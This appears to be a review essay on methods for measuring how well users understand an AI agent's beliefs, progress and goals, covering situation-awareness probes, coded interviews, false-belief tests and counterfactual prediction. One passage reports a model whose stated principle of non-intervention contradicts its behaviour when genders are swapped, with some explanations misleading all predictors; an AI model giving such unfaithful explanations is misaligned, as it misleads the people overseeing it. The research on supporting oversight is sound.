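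SPAM is the better fit for a user who can always consult a trace. Suppose two users both answer correctly that the agent has Tuesday as its date. The first takes 5 seconds, and the second takes 70 because he has to read the trace from the top. SAGAT might have marked the second user wrong, and an untimed open-book test would score them equally. SPAM shows that both can find the answer but that the second takes over a minute longer, which matters if the hold is about to lapse.

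A question asked with the trace open is a poorer guide to what the user will approve. In ordinary use, nobody asks her when the agent thinks the conference starts. She sees a request for payment and decides from what she has in mind, which a question with the trace hidden is more likely to capture. A study could use both methods. It could let her read as much of the trace as she likes, hide it just before she approves, and ask the questions, then reopen the trace and ask them again, timing her answers. The hidden-trace questions need to come first because otherwise she would already have looked up the answers. If she doesn't know the agent's date with the trace hidden but finds it within seconds once the trace is open, she probably didn't think to check it. If she can't find it even then, the problem may be in the trace.

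Response times are hard to interpret because some people answer quickly and carelessly, while others take time to check. SPAM also lets participants delay a question until a convenient moment, so the sample may underrepresent the busy periods when they know least. In studies of agents, a slow answer may only mean that the user reads slowly, so researchers should also time each user on a few neutral look-ups.

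### How strong is the evidence?

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021, *Human Factors* 63, 124–150) is the largest comparison of SAGAT and SPAM. Endsley examined 243 studies and calculated each measure's sensitivity as the percentage of studies in which it detected a difference that theory predicted, such as one between two displays. Sensitivity was 94% for SAGAT, 64% for SPAM and 73% for other real-time questions. SAGAT and SPAM predicted performance equally well. The questions interfered with the work in 40% of the SPAM studies that she examined for intrusiveness.

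Endsley invented SAGAT, so these results need an independent check. The broadest one available is a review by Moens and colleagues (*Human Factors*, volume 68, pages 632–672), which draws on at least 477 studies. They also call SAGAT the current gold standard, but their review is less independent than it looks because all the evidence it presents for SAGAT's validity comes from Endsley's own reviews. In her defence, they note that those reviews cover more than 200 studies by many different researchers.

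They also give the numbers behind her percentages. The 94% applies to 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended, with real freezes, separate analysis by level or question, and an adequate sample. Across all 152 studies, the figure was 85.5%. Restricting the studies makes sense for judging the method at its best, but any measure will detect more differences in larger samples. Unless the SPAM studies passed through the same filter, 85.5% is the fairer comparison with SPAM's 64%. The 40% for intrusiveness represents 6 of 15 SPAM studies, compared with none of 11 for SAGAT. The Wilson intervals are 20% to 64% for SPAM and 0% to 26% for SAGAT, so SPAM is probably more intrusive, though by how much is unclear.

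The case for these questions is weakest on whether the answers predict performance. *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) criticized Endsley's analysis for selecting results by statistical significance. In a study of 20 people, a correlation must reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation is 0.2, only studies that overestimate it by chance will pass, and their average will be more than twice the true value. A meta-analysis led by Bakdash (2021) covered 678 results from 77 papers and ten measures of situation awareness. The average correlation with performance was 0.26, which corresponds to about 7% of the variation in performance, and individual effects could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87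 studies, describes the relationship as moderate.

The scores can be right even if the correlation is weak, but a study of whether users catch an agent's mistakes has to count the mistakes they catch rather than infer the number from their answers to questions.

There is even less evidence on whether SAGAT gives consistent results. Salmon and colleagues cite a study of four pilots that found correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 between repeated tests. In *Measuring situation awareness in health care providers*, Ghaderi, Esmaeili and colleagues (2023) assessed how well the questions in four versions of SAGAT covered the subject. They judged two versions sufficient, on evidence of moderate quality, and two inconsistent, on evidence of very low quality. Some studies also report how closely the answers to different questions correlate. In one study of nursing students that Moens and colleagues cite,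 this figure (Cronbach's alpha, for which 0.7 is a common minimum) ranged from 0.37 to 0.72. A low figure is not necessarily a flaw, because someone can know that the flight is on hold without knowing where the date came from.

All these results come from fields such as aviation, driving and health care. Most of the questions were about aircraft, traffic or patients, so the studies measured knowledge of the task and provide little evidence of how well people know what a language-model agent believes.

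### Do the questions change what people know?

Critics have worried most about SAGAT's interruptions. Endsley tested their effect on six former fighter pilots, who together flew 90 simulated missions against four computer-controlled aircraft. In a third of the missions, the pilots knew there would be no stop. In another third, they were warned of a possible stop that never came, and in the rest, the warning was followed by a two-minute freeze with questions. Neither the number of aircraft they shot down (p = 0.86) nor the number of times they were shot down (p = 0.22) differed significantly between the three conditions. However, six pilots are too few to rule out a modest effect, and they were shot down slightly more often when warned of a stop that didn't come. Endsley suggests that cautious researchers run half their trials without freezes as a check.

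A pilot may also fight just as well after a freeze but be thinking about his fuel for the first time because a question mentioned it. Moens and colleagues consider it unresolved whether questions change awareness itself, since the wording can hint at what is relevant. Salmon and colleagues raise the same objection to questions asked in real time. The problem is probably worse with SPAM, because the person can look up the answer on the spot.

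Endsley's defence is to draw questions at random from a pool so broad that nobody can prepare for them. This is plausible for a control room with 105 questions on quantities that operators monitor anyway. It would not work for the eight travel questions, because a single freeze would use them all up. The traveller may never have considered that the agent could have a different date from hers, and once asked about it, she will probably check the date on every later trip. Researchers could ask each person this question only once, at the first freeze, and ask a comparison group only about fares and hotels. If the people who were asked about the date then catch more wrong dates than the comparison group, they learned from the question what to look for.

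### Questions that are easy to mark

According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, which draws on Endsley's guidance, a SAGAT question should be relevant, clear and free of subjective judgement, and it should be easy to tell whether an answer is right. Ease of marking can conflict with relevance. For example, a question about how many hotels the agent has compared is easy to mark, but the number hardly matters. Moens and colleagues say that the scoring is objective but the choice of questions depends on expert judgement. They add that published guidance on how to derive questions remains largely conceptual, and that questions in published studies may be better than those in everyday use, which would make SAGAT look more valid than it usually is.

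Endsley recommends deriving every question from a decision. A researcher can apply this by asking whether a different answer should change what the user does. If the agent had Monday as its travel date, the traveller could approve a flight chosen for that date, but learning that the agent had compared nine hotels rather than seven would change nothing. The researcher can also give the questions to people who have read the original instructions but not the trace. They would probably answer the questions about the goal and the payment rule correctly, so those two questions show little about what the user learned on her return. Moens and colleagues also recommend that researchers always publish their questions so that others can judge them.

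### Measuring the body instead

Physiological measures don't require questions. The most common is eye tracking, which shows where a person looks and can run continuously. But people can look at something without taking it in, and Moens and colleagues report that eye tracking measures only the perception level of situation awareness. Of ten studies that compared it with SAGAT or a variant, four found a significant correlation. Workload, emotion and lighting also affect the readings.

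In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), including Endsley, measured brain activity in two ways while people either worked on several computer tasks at once or only monitored the automation. An engagement index from scalp electrodes predicted SAGAT scores in 29 participants, even after the researchers controlled for workload, difficulty and performance. Blood oxygen in the brain, measured with light in 24 participants, showed no relationship with the scores. People who only monitored the automation scored about half as high on SAGAT as those who did the tasks themselves. This is worrying for anyone who supervises an agent, although the study used a laboratory task without a language model.

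An engagement index might show that the traveller has stopped paying attention to the trace, but not which day she thinks the agent has in mind. Festa and colleagues still needed SAGAT to check whether their index was valid.

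## What do interviews show that fixed questions miss?

A multiple-choice question can only reveal mistakes that its author thought of. The question about where the agent got its date had four options: last year's page, this year's page, the traveller's instructions and an email from the organizers. If the traveller thinks the agent read the date in her calendar, she has to pick an answer she doesn't believe, and the researcher doesn't learn what she actually thinks. She might later correct the date in her calendar and expect the agent to notice.

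An interview can show why a user gave a right answer. Two users may both say that the agent will book a hotel next, one because she read the plan and the other because that is what she would do herself. Explaining an answer can also expose gaps in understanding that users hadn't noticed. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) points out that people sometimes overestimate how well they understand complex systems, and that asking them to spell out their reasoning can correct the overestimate.

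*[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027), a proposal for a workshop planned for that year, gives an example involving coding agents. Programmers list files in a *.gitignore* file to keep them out of a project's shared history. A user who believes the agent can't read the listed files may unintentionally send confidential data to the company that runs the model. This is an illustration rather than a finding, but a researcher who had never heard a user express this belief would be unlikely to write a question about it.

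### Five ways to get an account

Hoffman and colleagues catalogue methods from cognitive psychology, education and the design of expert systems. They had in mind AI systems that explain their decisions, and wrote before language-model agents existed in their present form. Five of the methods would suit the traveller:

| Procedure | Possible prompt | When | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | "Say whatever goes through your mind as you read." | While she reads the trace | Recordings take a long time to transcribe and analyse |
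| Interview after the task | "What has the agent done, and why?" | After she approves or refuses the flight | Much depends on the interviewer's questions |
| Interview cued by a replay | "What did you think was happening here?" | After the task, while she watches a recording | The recording may show her things she missed |
| Explaining the agent to someone else | "Tell a colleague how it plans a trip." | After the task | Explaining teaches the person who explains |
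| Drawing its process | "Draw the steps from your request to a booking." | After the task | Drawings take time to make |

Thinking aloud is the only one of these methods that records her thoughts before she decides. If she reads out "starts Tuesday" and moves on, the researcher knows she saw the date and did not comment on it.

When the user was away for most of the task, the replay should be a recording of her own screen, which reminds her of what she saw. A replay of the agent's whole hour would show her steps she never read, and she might describe them as if she had known about them during the task. The recording should also stop before the outcome.

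Hoffman and colleagues accept that people cannot say everything they understand, or say it well, but think people can describe a good deal with structured prompts. They suggest asking, among other things, when the system might go wrong. A traveller who answers "when it finds an old page" has a useful mental model of the agent, even if she hasn't noticed that it found one this time.

Drawing a diagram makes a user show what she thinks depends on what. If she draws an arrow from the starting date to the flight but none to the hotel, she may not expect a mistake in the date to affect the hotel booking. But a good drawing does not guarantee good predictions. Hoffman and colleagues cite a study in which the two did not go together.

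### Which mistakes a method can find

Schrills and Franke (2020), in *How to Answer Why*, compare methods by the mistakes each can reveal. They treat a mental model as a set of elements and the relations between them. A user can leave out an element that matters, include one that doesn't, or connect the elements wrongly. The traveller might not know the agent reads web pages, might think it uses her calendar, or might believe it chose the flight to fit the hotel when the date determined both.

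Asking a user to list what the agent takes into account can reveal elements she has missed or wrongly included. Asking her which elements go together also reveals some wrong connections. Only a method that records direction, such as a drawing with arrows, can show that she thinks the hotel determines the flight. This comparison rests on argument, since Schrills and Franke did not try the methods on anyone.

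They also propose a test that is easier to mark than an interview. Participants would watch a mock medical AI classify patients by rules the researchers wrote, and then reconstruct the rules from lists. A participant might choose "blood glucose above a certain level", then "fatigue", then "makes diabetes more likely". The researchers could see which part of a rule someone has wrong; they could not learn this by counting correct predictions. But as with a multiple-choice question, participants can't choose the calendar unless it is listed, so researchers would first need interviews to find out what to list.

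### Turning talk into data

To compare open answers, researchers have to break them into parts. Hoffman and colleagues, for example, count ten concepts, seven relations and six propositions in a three-sentence explanation of a car's cruise control. The share of these that a user includes in her own explanation suggests how complete her mental model is.

Suppose the traveller gives this account:

"It found a cheap flight for Monday evening and is holding it for me. The conference starts on Tuesday, which it got from my calendar. Next it'll book a hotel. It always checks with me before it does anything."

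A coder splits the user's account into claims and compares them with the answer key. A claim is correct if it matches the key, wrong if it contradicts it, and unsupported if the key can't settle it. Anything on the key that the user leaves out is coded as missing.

| Her claim | Answer key | Code |
|---|---|---|
| A flight landing on Monday evening is on hold | The same | Correct |
| The agent chose it because it was cheap | No reliable record of the reason | Unsupported |
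| The agent has Tuesday as the starting day | The same | Correct |
| It got the day from her calendar | Last year's conference page | Wrong |
| It will book a hotel next | The same | Correct |
| It checks with her before doing anything | It asks only before paying | Wrong |
| None | The goal is to arrive in time for the opening | Missing |
| None | The agent's notes leave her last night undecided | Missing |
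| None | It will place a new hold if the airline drops this one | Missing |

Three of her six claims are correct, and they cover three of the eight items on the key. Researchers should report both figures, because a talkative user can cover more of the key while making more incorrect claims.

She may know something that was coded as "missing". She surely knows why she is travelling and probably thought it too obvious to mention. An interviewer should ask everyone "Is there anything else?" before a coder records an item as missing. Her remark about Tuesday is also ambiguous, because she seems to share the agent's mistake. The interviewer should ask separately about the event and the agent.

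### How far two coders agree

Because such decisions involve judgement, two people should code the same material independently. Suppose they code 100 items from several travellers and agree on 79. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, since both use "correct" for half the items. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the proportion of items on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the proportion on which they would agree if each assigned codes at random but used each code as often as before. To find pₑ we multiply the two coders' rates for each code and add up the results:

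| Code | First coder | Second coder | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 50% | 25.0% |
| Wrong | 20% | 18% | 3.6% |
| Missing | 20% | 21% | 4.2% |
| Unsupported | 10% | 11% | 1.1% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 33.9% |

Kappa is (0.79 − 0.339)/(1 − 0.339), or 0.68. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one code is rare. Suppose two coders each call 10 out of 100 claims wrong, and they agree on 90 of the 100. Chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so kappa is only 0.44. In a study of misunderstandings, the 90% agreement rate would be misleading, because the coders agree on only five of the 15 claims that either of them called wrong.

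Kappa measures only how much the coders agree, so two coders who use the same faulty answer key can agree perfectly and still be wrong. The coders also need to settle how to split the answers into claims before coding, because kappa requires both to code the same items.

### Lay people describe a game-playing agent

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, coded descriptions typed by 124 people, none of whom had taken an AI course. Their agent controlled a tank in a simple game and had trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. On each turn it had to attack one of four objects. It won points for damaging enemies and lost points if it or its friends were damaged. For each possible attack, it predicted six kinds of future reward, such as the points for destroying an enemy fort, and chose the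 attack with the highest total.

One group saw only the game. A second also saw saliency maps, which highlight the objects that most affected the agent's predictions. A third saw the game with bars showing the six predicted rewards, and a fourth saw the game with both. On each of 14 turns, participants predicted the agent's attack and typed their reasons. They then saw what the agent did, along with any explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the agent worked.

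The researchers scored these final descriptions with 18 codes. Four basic ideas earned 25 points each: the agent acts consistently, maximizes its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. Further insights earned small bonuses, and most mistakes lost a few points. Two researchers coded a fifth of the answers and reached 90.2% agreement on the Jaccard index, then one of them coded the rest. The index divides the number of codes that both coders assigned by the number that at least one assigned, so the many claims that both leave unmarked cannot inflate it. In the example where at least one coder marked 15 claims as wrong, it would be 33%. The index does not correct for chance agreement.

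People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored higher than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). The sums of squares that Anderson and colleagues report imply a gap of about 23 points. The standard deviation within the groups was about 31 points, so many people who saw both explanations still scored below the average of those who saw neither. Across all participants, scores differed significantly between those who saw reward bars and those who didn't (p = 0.012), but the same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

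The open question also showed who had understood one of the agent's false beliefs. While it was learning, the agent sometimes attacked at random and hit its friends. After the random attacks stopped, its predictions still included the points lost through such accidents, so it expected to lose points for harming friends even when it attacked an enemy. Only eight of the 124 participants described this, and all eight had seen the reward bars. Asking whether the agent would attack a friend would not have identified them, because anyone could have predicted that it would avoid doing so whenever it had another choice.

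The scoring has a weakness because the four basic ideas described what the designers wanted the agent to do. On the sixth turn, the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health. A participant who had seen no explanations predicted this correctly, and for that reason. Another, who had seen both kinds, predicted a different target, partly because "it attacks enemies with more HP" (health points). That rule would have earned credit in a final description. A high score therefore showed that a participant understood the design, but not necessarily that they knew what the agent would do.

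On three of the 14 turns, the group that saw both explanations also predicted worst, while the group that saw none predicted best. Information overload may be part of the reason. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), a shorter paper on the experiment, reports that people with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

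The reasons people typed with their predictions help interpret correct answers. One participant wrote "I'll attack the enemy, not my ally", which describes what they would do in the agent's place. Such a prediction can be correct even if the person knows nothing about the agent. Other reasons were too vague to code with confidence. When participants called an object the "biggest threat", Anderson and colleagues couldn't tell whether the participants had compared the objects on the map or gone by a feeling.

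The study measured what participants knew about an agent, rather than how satisfied they were with its explanations. But the agent was a small program with four choices per turn, and the final question was about how it worked in general. The study did not test whether participants knew how far the agent had got in its task, which users of a language-model agent also need to know.

### Comparing one study with another

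Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, systematically reviewed 88 studies that elicited people's mental models of AI systems. Some studies evaluated what people understood about a particular system, while others explored their theories about a whole class of systems. If a traveller says that AI agents generally believe whatever they read, a researcher cannot score that claim against the trace of one trip. The studies also defined mental models differently. Some looked for knowledge of how a system behaves or works inside, and others for analogies or comparisons with a person. Researchers chose methods based more on the type of system and the habits of their research community than on any theory of mental models.

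The workshop proposal sorts the methods into four families: interviews and open questions, participant-led accounts such as thinking aloud, structured judgements, and drawings or card sorts. The structured judgements include both comprehension scales and prediction tests, although a scale usually records how well people think they understand, whereas a prediction can turn out wrong. Sanchez and colleagues leave open whether researchers can meaningfully compare results from different methods.

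For now, it seems safest to compare groups within a study that used the same prompts, answer key and coding rules for everyone. Scores of 60% on coded interviews in one study and on multiple-choice questions in another may reflect quite different levels of knowledge. Researchers could make later comparisons easier by publishing their prompts, coding rules and some coded answers.

### Can we believe what people tell us?

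People may work out a reason for a choice afterwards and sincerely report it as the one they had. A traveller who refused the flight because of its price may hear about the missed opening and then remember noticing the arrival time. Anderson and colleagues collected reasons before participants saw the agent's move, which rules out hindsight about the move. But even a reason given within seconds may not be the one that produced the choice. Hoffman and colleagues cite an experiment with a simulated industrial process in which people could perform well despite a limited or even incorrect understanding of the process.

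Researchers can test people's stated reasons much as they test an agent's. If travellers say they refused the flight because it lands too late, researchers could show a comparable group the same trace with an earlier arrival. If just as many refuse, lateness probably wasn't the deciding reason for most people. This works for groups, but it can't show which individuals gave their real reason.

Articulate people may also appear to understand more than they do. In Anderson and colleagues' experiment, engineering students and experienced gamers tended to write better descriptions in the two groups without reward bars, but their background had no consistent effect on predictions. It may have helped them find the words, or given them general knowledge of games that did not improve their predictions. Researchers can reduce the advantage of being articulate by marking claims rather than style and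 by letting people point or draw. Neither removes it entirely, because someone who says more has more chances to mention an item on the marking key. To test a display, researchers can compare each person's accounts before and after using it, although the first interview may affect the second.

Interviews can change the understanding they are supposed to record. Hoffman and colleagues report that explaining something to oneself improves learning. They count this as a strength of the method, which it is for teaching, but it is a problem for measurement. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, add that experimental procedures tacitly make participants explain things to themselves. In Anderson and colleagues' study, even participants who saw no explanations had to justify 14 predictions before they described the agent, which few ordinary users would do. Their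 predictions did not visibly improve over the session, but the turns varied so much in difficulty that some learning could have gone unnoticed.

The usual remedy is to interview only some of the participants and compare their later performance with that of the others. Hoffman and colleagues consider 10 to 12 representative people enough for eliciting mental models. A sample of that size is reasonable for finding common misunderstandings, but it can easily miss rare ones. If one user in ten believes that the agent reads their calendar, there is about a 28% chance that nobody in a random sample of 12 believes this (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28).

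### Combining interviews with probe questions

When researchers do not yet know how people misunderstand an agent, they should start with interviews and use the mistakes they hear as options in the probe questions. In the travel study, "your calendar" would replace one of the less plausible sources. Researchers can then ask enough people these questions to estimate how common each mistake is. If they only want to compare two displays and have already tested their questions this way, they may not need more interviews.

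In the main study, the probe questions should come at the moment of approval, while a longer interview can wait until after the last pause, when it can no longer affect the answers. Mueller and colleagues similarly recommend studying mental models by asking for predictions during the experiment and interviewing people afterwards. Hoffman and colleagues also advise asking people how confident they are in their predictions and why they expect that result.

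A user's answers to fixed questions and interview questions will sometimes conflict. A traveller might choose "last year's conference page" from the list and then tell the interviewer that the agent used her calendar. She may have guessed, or recognized the page's name without knowing what the agent took from it. The researcher should keep both answers and ask her to point to where the date first appears in the trace.

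## Can users work out what an agent has seen and predict what it will do?

A user who struggles to describe an agent in an interview may still be able to predict what it will do. A researcher can test this by asking her what the agent will do next, letting it run, and comparing her answer with what it does. This method doesn't require anyone to code her words.

### The false-belief test

In 1983, the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the best-known test of this kind, which was designed for children. In the story, a character puts an object in one place and leaves, and someone moves it while he is away. The child, who knows about the move, has to say where the character will look for the object. The right answer is the old place, because the character still believes the object is there. A child who goes by where the object really is will name the new place.

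Like the two questions about the conference date, the test works only because the character's belief differs from the facts. If he had watched the move, a child who never thought about the character's beliefs would still name the right place.

In the traveller's version, the organizers move the conference to the university across town while the agent is comparing hotels near the congress centre. They email everyone who has registered, and the traveller reads the email. Where will the agent look for hotels next? If it cannot read her email and has not found the news elsewhere, it will keep looking near the congress centre.

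### The perceptual belief problem

To work out what an agent has seen, a user has to know, for example, whether it can read her email. Most people know from experience that someone who has left a room can't see what happens in it, but they have no such experience with machines. Thellman and Ziemke's *The Perceptual Belief Problem* is named after the difficulty of judging what a robot, using its sensors, knows or believes about its surroundings. People who misjudge this have trouble talking to the robot about objects and adapting to events around it.

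Thellman and Ziemke wrote about social robots, but the problem may be worse with software agents, which have no head or camera to suggest where they are looking.

### Four experiments with a robot behind a curtain

In *Do You See what I See?*, Thellman and Ziemke (2020) gave 155 adults a false-belief test using videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot. A ball lay in one of two baskets in front of the robot. An experimenter drew a curtain between the robot and the baskets and moved the ball to the other basket. The robot then had to point to the ball.

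An eye tracker recorded whether participants glanced at one of the arms before it moved, and the researchers took this glance as a prediction. Because participants did not have to answer questions, this method avoids the hints that a probe question can give. In a practice trial of the first experiment, 20 of the 22 people who glanced early looked at the correct arm, so the measure seems to capture what people expect.

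The first experiment compared two curtains, and the second added noise:

| Condition | Participants | Early glances | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque curtain, silent move | 30 | 13 | 11 towards the old basket (p = 0.022) |
| Transparent curtain, silent move | 30 | 10 | 4 towards the old basket, 6 towards the new one (p = 0.754) |
| Opaque curtain, noisy move | 30 | 8 | All 8 towards the same basket (p = 0.008) |

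With the opaque curtain, most people expected the robot to make the same mistake a person would. A person would have seen the move through the transparent curtain, but the glances in that condition were almost evenly split. Ten glances are too few to tell real uncertainty from a moderate tendency. Thellman and Ziemke calculate that they would have needed at least 30 to do so.

In the noisy condition, the baskets made distinctive sounds from which a person could have worked out where the ball had gone. Thellman and Ziemke conclude that people expected the robot to work this out too. However, they write that all eight glances went to the left arm, which by their own coding would mean the opposite. Their conclusion holds only if "left" is a mistake for "right".

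In the third experiment, the 60 people from the first saw the robot defy human expectations by finding the ball despite the opaque curtain or failing to find it despite the transparent one. The share of correct glances rose from 26% to 64% after one example, then was 73%, 75% and 69% in the remaining three trials (p = 0.003 for the trend over all five). Thellman and Ziemke infer that people adjusted their idea of what the robot could see. But the ball and the correct arm changed sides on every trial, so people could have just learned to expect the other arm each time. A trial in which the ball stayed on the same side would have distinguished the two explanations.

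The fourth experiment tested whether it helps to tell people what a robot can perceive. Before each of three videos, 32 people read a notice, for example that the robot could see through structures that are opaque to humans. Another 33 people got no notice. In the first group, 24 of 38 glances were correct (63%), compared with 16 of 36 in the second (44%), but the difference was not significant (p = 0.106). The notice helped in the opaque-curtain trial, by 42 percentage points (p = 0.020). Thellman and Ziemke conclude that such information may have limited value. Their data are also compatible with a large benefit, since a rough 95% interval for the overall difference runs from −4 to 41 percentage points.

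On average, only 38% of participants gave a usable glance in a test trial, and they may differ from the rest. Eye movements are also indirect evidence. *A second look at automatic theory of mind* found, across eight studies, that a different indirect sign of belief tracking in adults came from the timing of an attention check. The robot in the videos had no working vision, so the first two experiments show what people assume about a robot, not how often they are right. None of the four involved a language-model agent.

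### What does the robot think someone intends?

A first-order belief is about the world, such as where a ball is, while a second-order belief is about someone else's mental state, such as whether they are trying to deceive you. *Does the Robot Know It Is Being Distracted?* (Thellman, Koenders and colleagues, 2024) studied whether people attribute second-order beliefs to robots. In an online experiment, a group of 155 people watched someone distract a robot and move a ball from one cup to another while the robot looked away. 19% predicted that the robot would still find the ball, and the researchers took this to mean that they thought the robot knew about the deception.

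Participants who made this assumption were less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot when negotiating over resources, according to Thellman and de Graaf's earlier account of the findings, *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*. But their predictions did not affect how they rated the robot's second-order reasoning when asked directly. Seeing the robot find the ball changed people's ratings but not their behaviour in the negotiation game. A questionnaire and a prediction test can therefore give different results about what the same person thinks of a machine.

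The 19% figure is hard to interpret, because people would make the same prediction if they simply named the cup with the ball under it, or if they thought the robot had a camera in the back of its head. A researcher could show a different group a video in which the ball rolls under the other cup by accident. If the same share predict that the robot will find it, the answers have little to do with deception.

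Second-order beliefs matter for the traveller too. Suppose the agent writes in its trace that the hold on the flight expires at six, and then acts as if she knows. If she assumes the agent knows she hasn't opened the trace, she will wait for a reminder it won't send. These experiments did not test whether users of language-model agents make such mistakes.

### Forward and counterfactual prediction

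In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed testing explanations of AI systems by whether they help people predict what the system will do. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes the two main forms of this test. In forward prediction, a person sees an input and has to state the system's output. In counterfactual prediction, she sees an input and the resulting output, and has to say what the system would do if the input were different. The traveller might face these questions:

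- Forward: "What will the agent do next?"
- Counterfactual: "What would it have done if this year's page had come up first?"

*Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses a variant in which participants must change the input themselves so that the AI gives a different answer. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal preferred changes prepared in advance because these are easier to use on a large scale.

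Forward prediction is easy to adapt to agents. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), for example, people watched three complete runs by an agent in a small grid world, then saw the first 19 actions of another run and predicted how it would continue. Some of the agents followed scripts, so the researchers knew the rules behind those agents' behaviour.

To find out how much an explanation helps, researchers need a baseline of people who see the same examples without it. Otherwise they would credit the explanation with everything people could work out from the examples or already knew. The gain is

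gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation

If accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, the gain is 10 points. Because a high baseline leaves less room for improvement, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain by the largest one possible:

normalized gain = gain / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

This gives 0.10/0.40, or 0.25, so the explanation produced a quarter of the possible improvement. A negative score means the explanation misled people. When the baseline is close to 100%, a few answers can change the score a lot.

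### From yes-or-no questions to current models

Yanda Chen and colleagues brought counterfactual prediction to language models' explanations in work from 2023 and 2024, but they measured prediction accuracy only when the explanations were available. Later studies broadened the tasks and added a baseline without explanations. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) moved from yes-or-no questions to generated text, which is closer to an agent's work. Explanations helped users predict news summaries, but left much room for improvement with medical suggestions.

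In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict its answer to a changed version of the question. After this baseline, participants read GPT-4's explanation of its first answer and predicted again. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. With 700 predictions in each phase, the two-point gain in accuracy could well be chance. The rise in confidence is much larger, but part of it may come from seeing the question a second time. Researchers could measure that part by adding a comparison group that predicts again without reading an explanation.

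Hong and Roth also used language models as predictors. Explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points on average and a stronger model's by about 15, far more than they raised people's. On the questions that people answered, the model's prediction matched theirs only about 60% of the time, when random guessing between the two possible answers would match 50% of the time. Using language models as stand-ins for users would therefore be risky.

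This limits what other recent results can show about users. Mayne and colleagues used five language models as predictors to test the explanations of 18 models. A typical question asked whether a patient had heart disease, and the changed version altered at most two details about the patient. Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, a normalized gain of 11% to 37%. However, most of this gain remained when they replaced a model's explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. For the Claude 4.5 models, the normalized gain was 30.2% with their own explanations and 28.0% with the replacements. Most of the benefit apparently came from having a plausible reason for the answer, whichever model wrote it.

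Some explanations made predictions worse. GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

### Comparing what the user and the agent would rank highest

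A user may also want to know what an agent is trying to achieve. In reinforcement learning, the goal takes the form of a reward function, a formula that scores what the agent does. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, proposed four tests of how well a person understands it:

| Test | The person's task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Free response | Describe what the robot considers and how important each factor is | Items shared with the real function, divided by all items in either |
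| Feature selection | Choose the factors from a list and weight them | The same |
| Preference | Pick the best of several courses of action | Share of correct choices |
| Best demonstration | Show the best course of action | 1 − (best possible reward − reward of her choice) / best possible reward |

Suppose that the travel agent starts each itinerary at 1,000 points and subtracts one point per euro and 20 per hour of travel. It has four itineraries to choose from:

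| Itinerary | Fare | Travel time | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €180 | 9 hours | 640 |
| B | €260 | 4 hours | 660 |
| C | €320 | 3 hours | 620 |
| D | €240 | 8 hours | 600 |

The agent's ranking is B, A, C, D. A user who thinks it ranks by lowest fare alone would predict A, D, B, C. Kendall's tau compares two rankings by checking whether they put each pair of itineraries in the same order. It is the number of pairs on which they agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. This user agrees with the agent on three of the six pairs, so her tau is (3 − 3)/6, or 0. A perfect match would score 1 and a complete reversal −1.

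A second user knows that the agent considers both fare and time, but thinks the penalty for each hour is 40 points. Her ranking is B, C, A, D, and her tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. If the researcher had asked only which trip the agent would book, she would have got full marks, even though her penalty is twice the agent's. But four itineraries are too few for a reliable score, because a random ranking reaches 0.67 or more one time in six.

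The user who considers only the fare shows why the choice of test matters. On feature selection, she names one of three items (fare, travel time and their relative weight) and scores 0.33. On best demonstration, she would choose A and score 1 − (660 − 640)/660, or 0.97, because A is only 20 points below the best itinerary even though she ignored travel time. The second score also depends on the arbitrary starting value. If every itinerary started at 500 points, her score would fall to 0.88, even though her choice and the agent's ranking would stay the same.

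*Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming* (Sanneman and Shah, 2023) followed up the proposal with a validation study. *Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) reports that the study tested four metrics in an experiment with people, then used factor analysis to look for groups of scores that rise and fall together. It found two components. Feature alignment is how closely a person's factors and weights match the agent's, and policy alignment is how similarly the two would act. A single total score could therefore hide that a user is good at one and poor at the other. The study concerned autonomous agents with known reward functions, and it measured people's knowledge rather than their own opinion of how much they knew.

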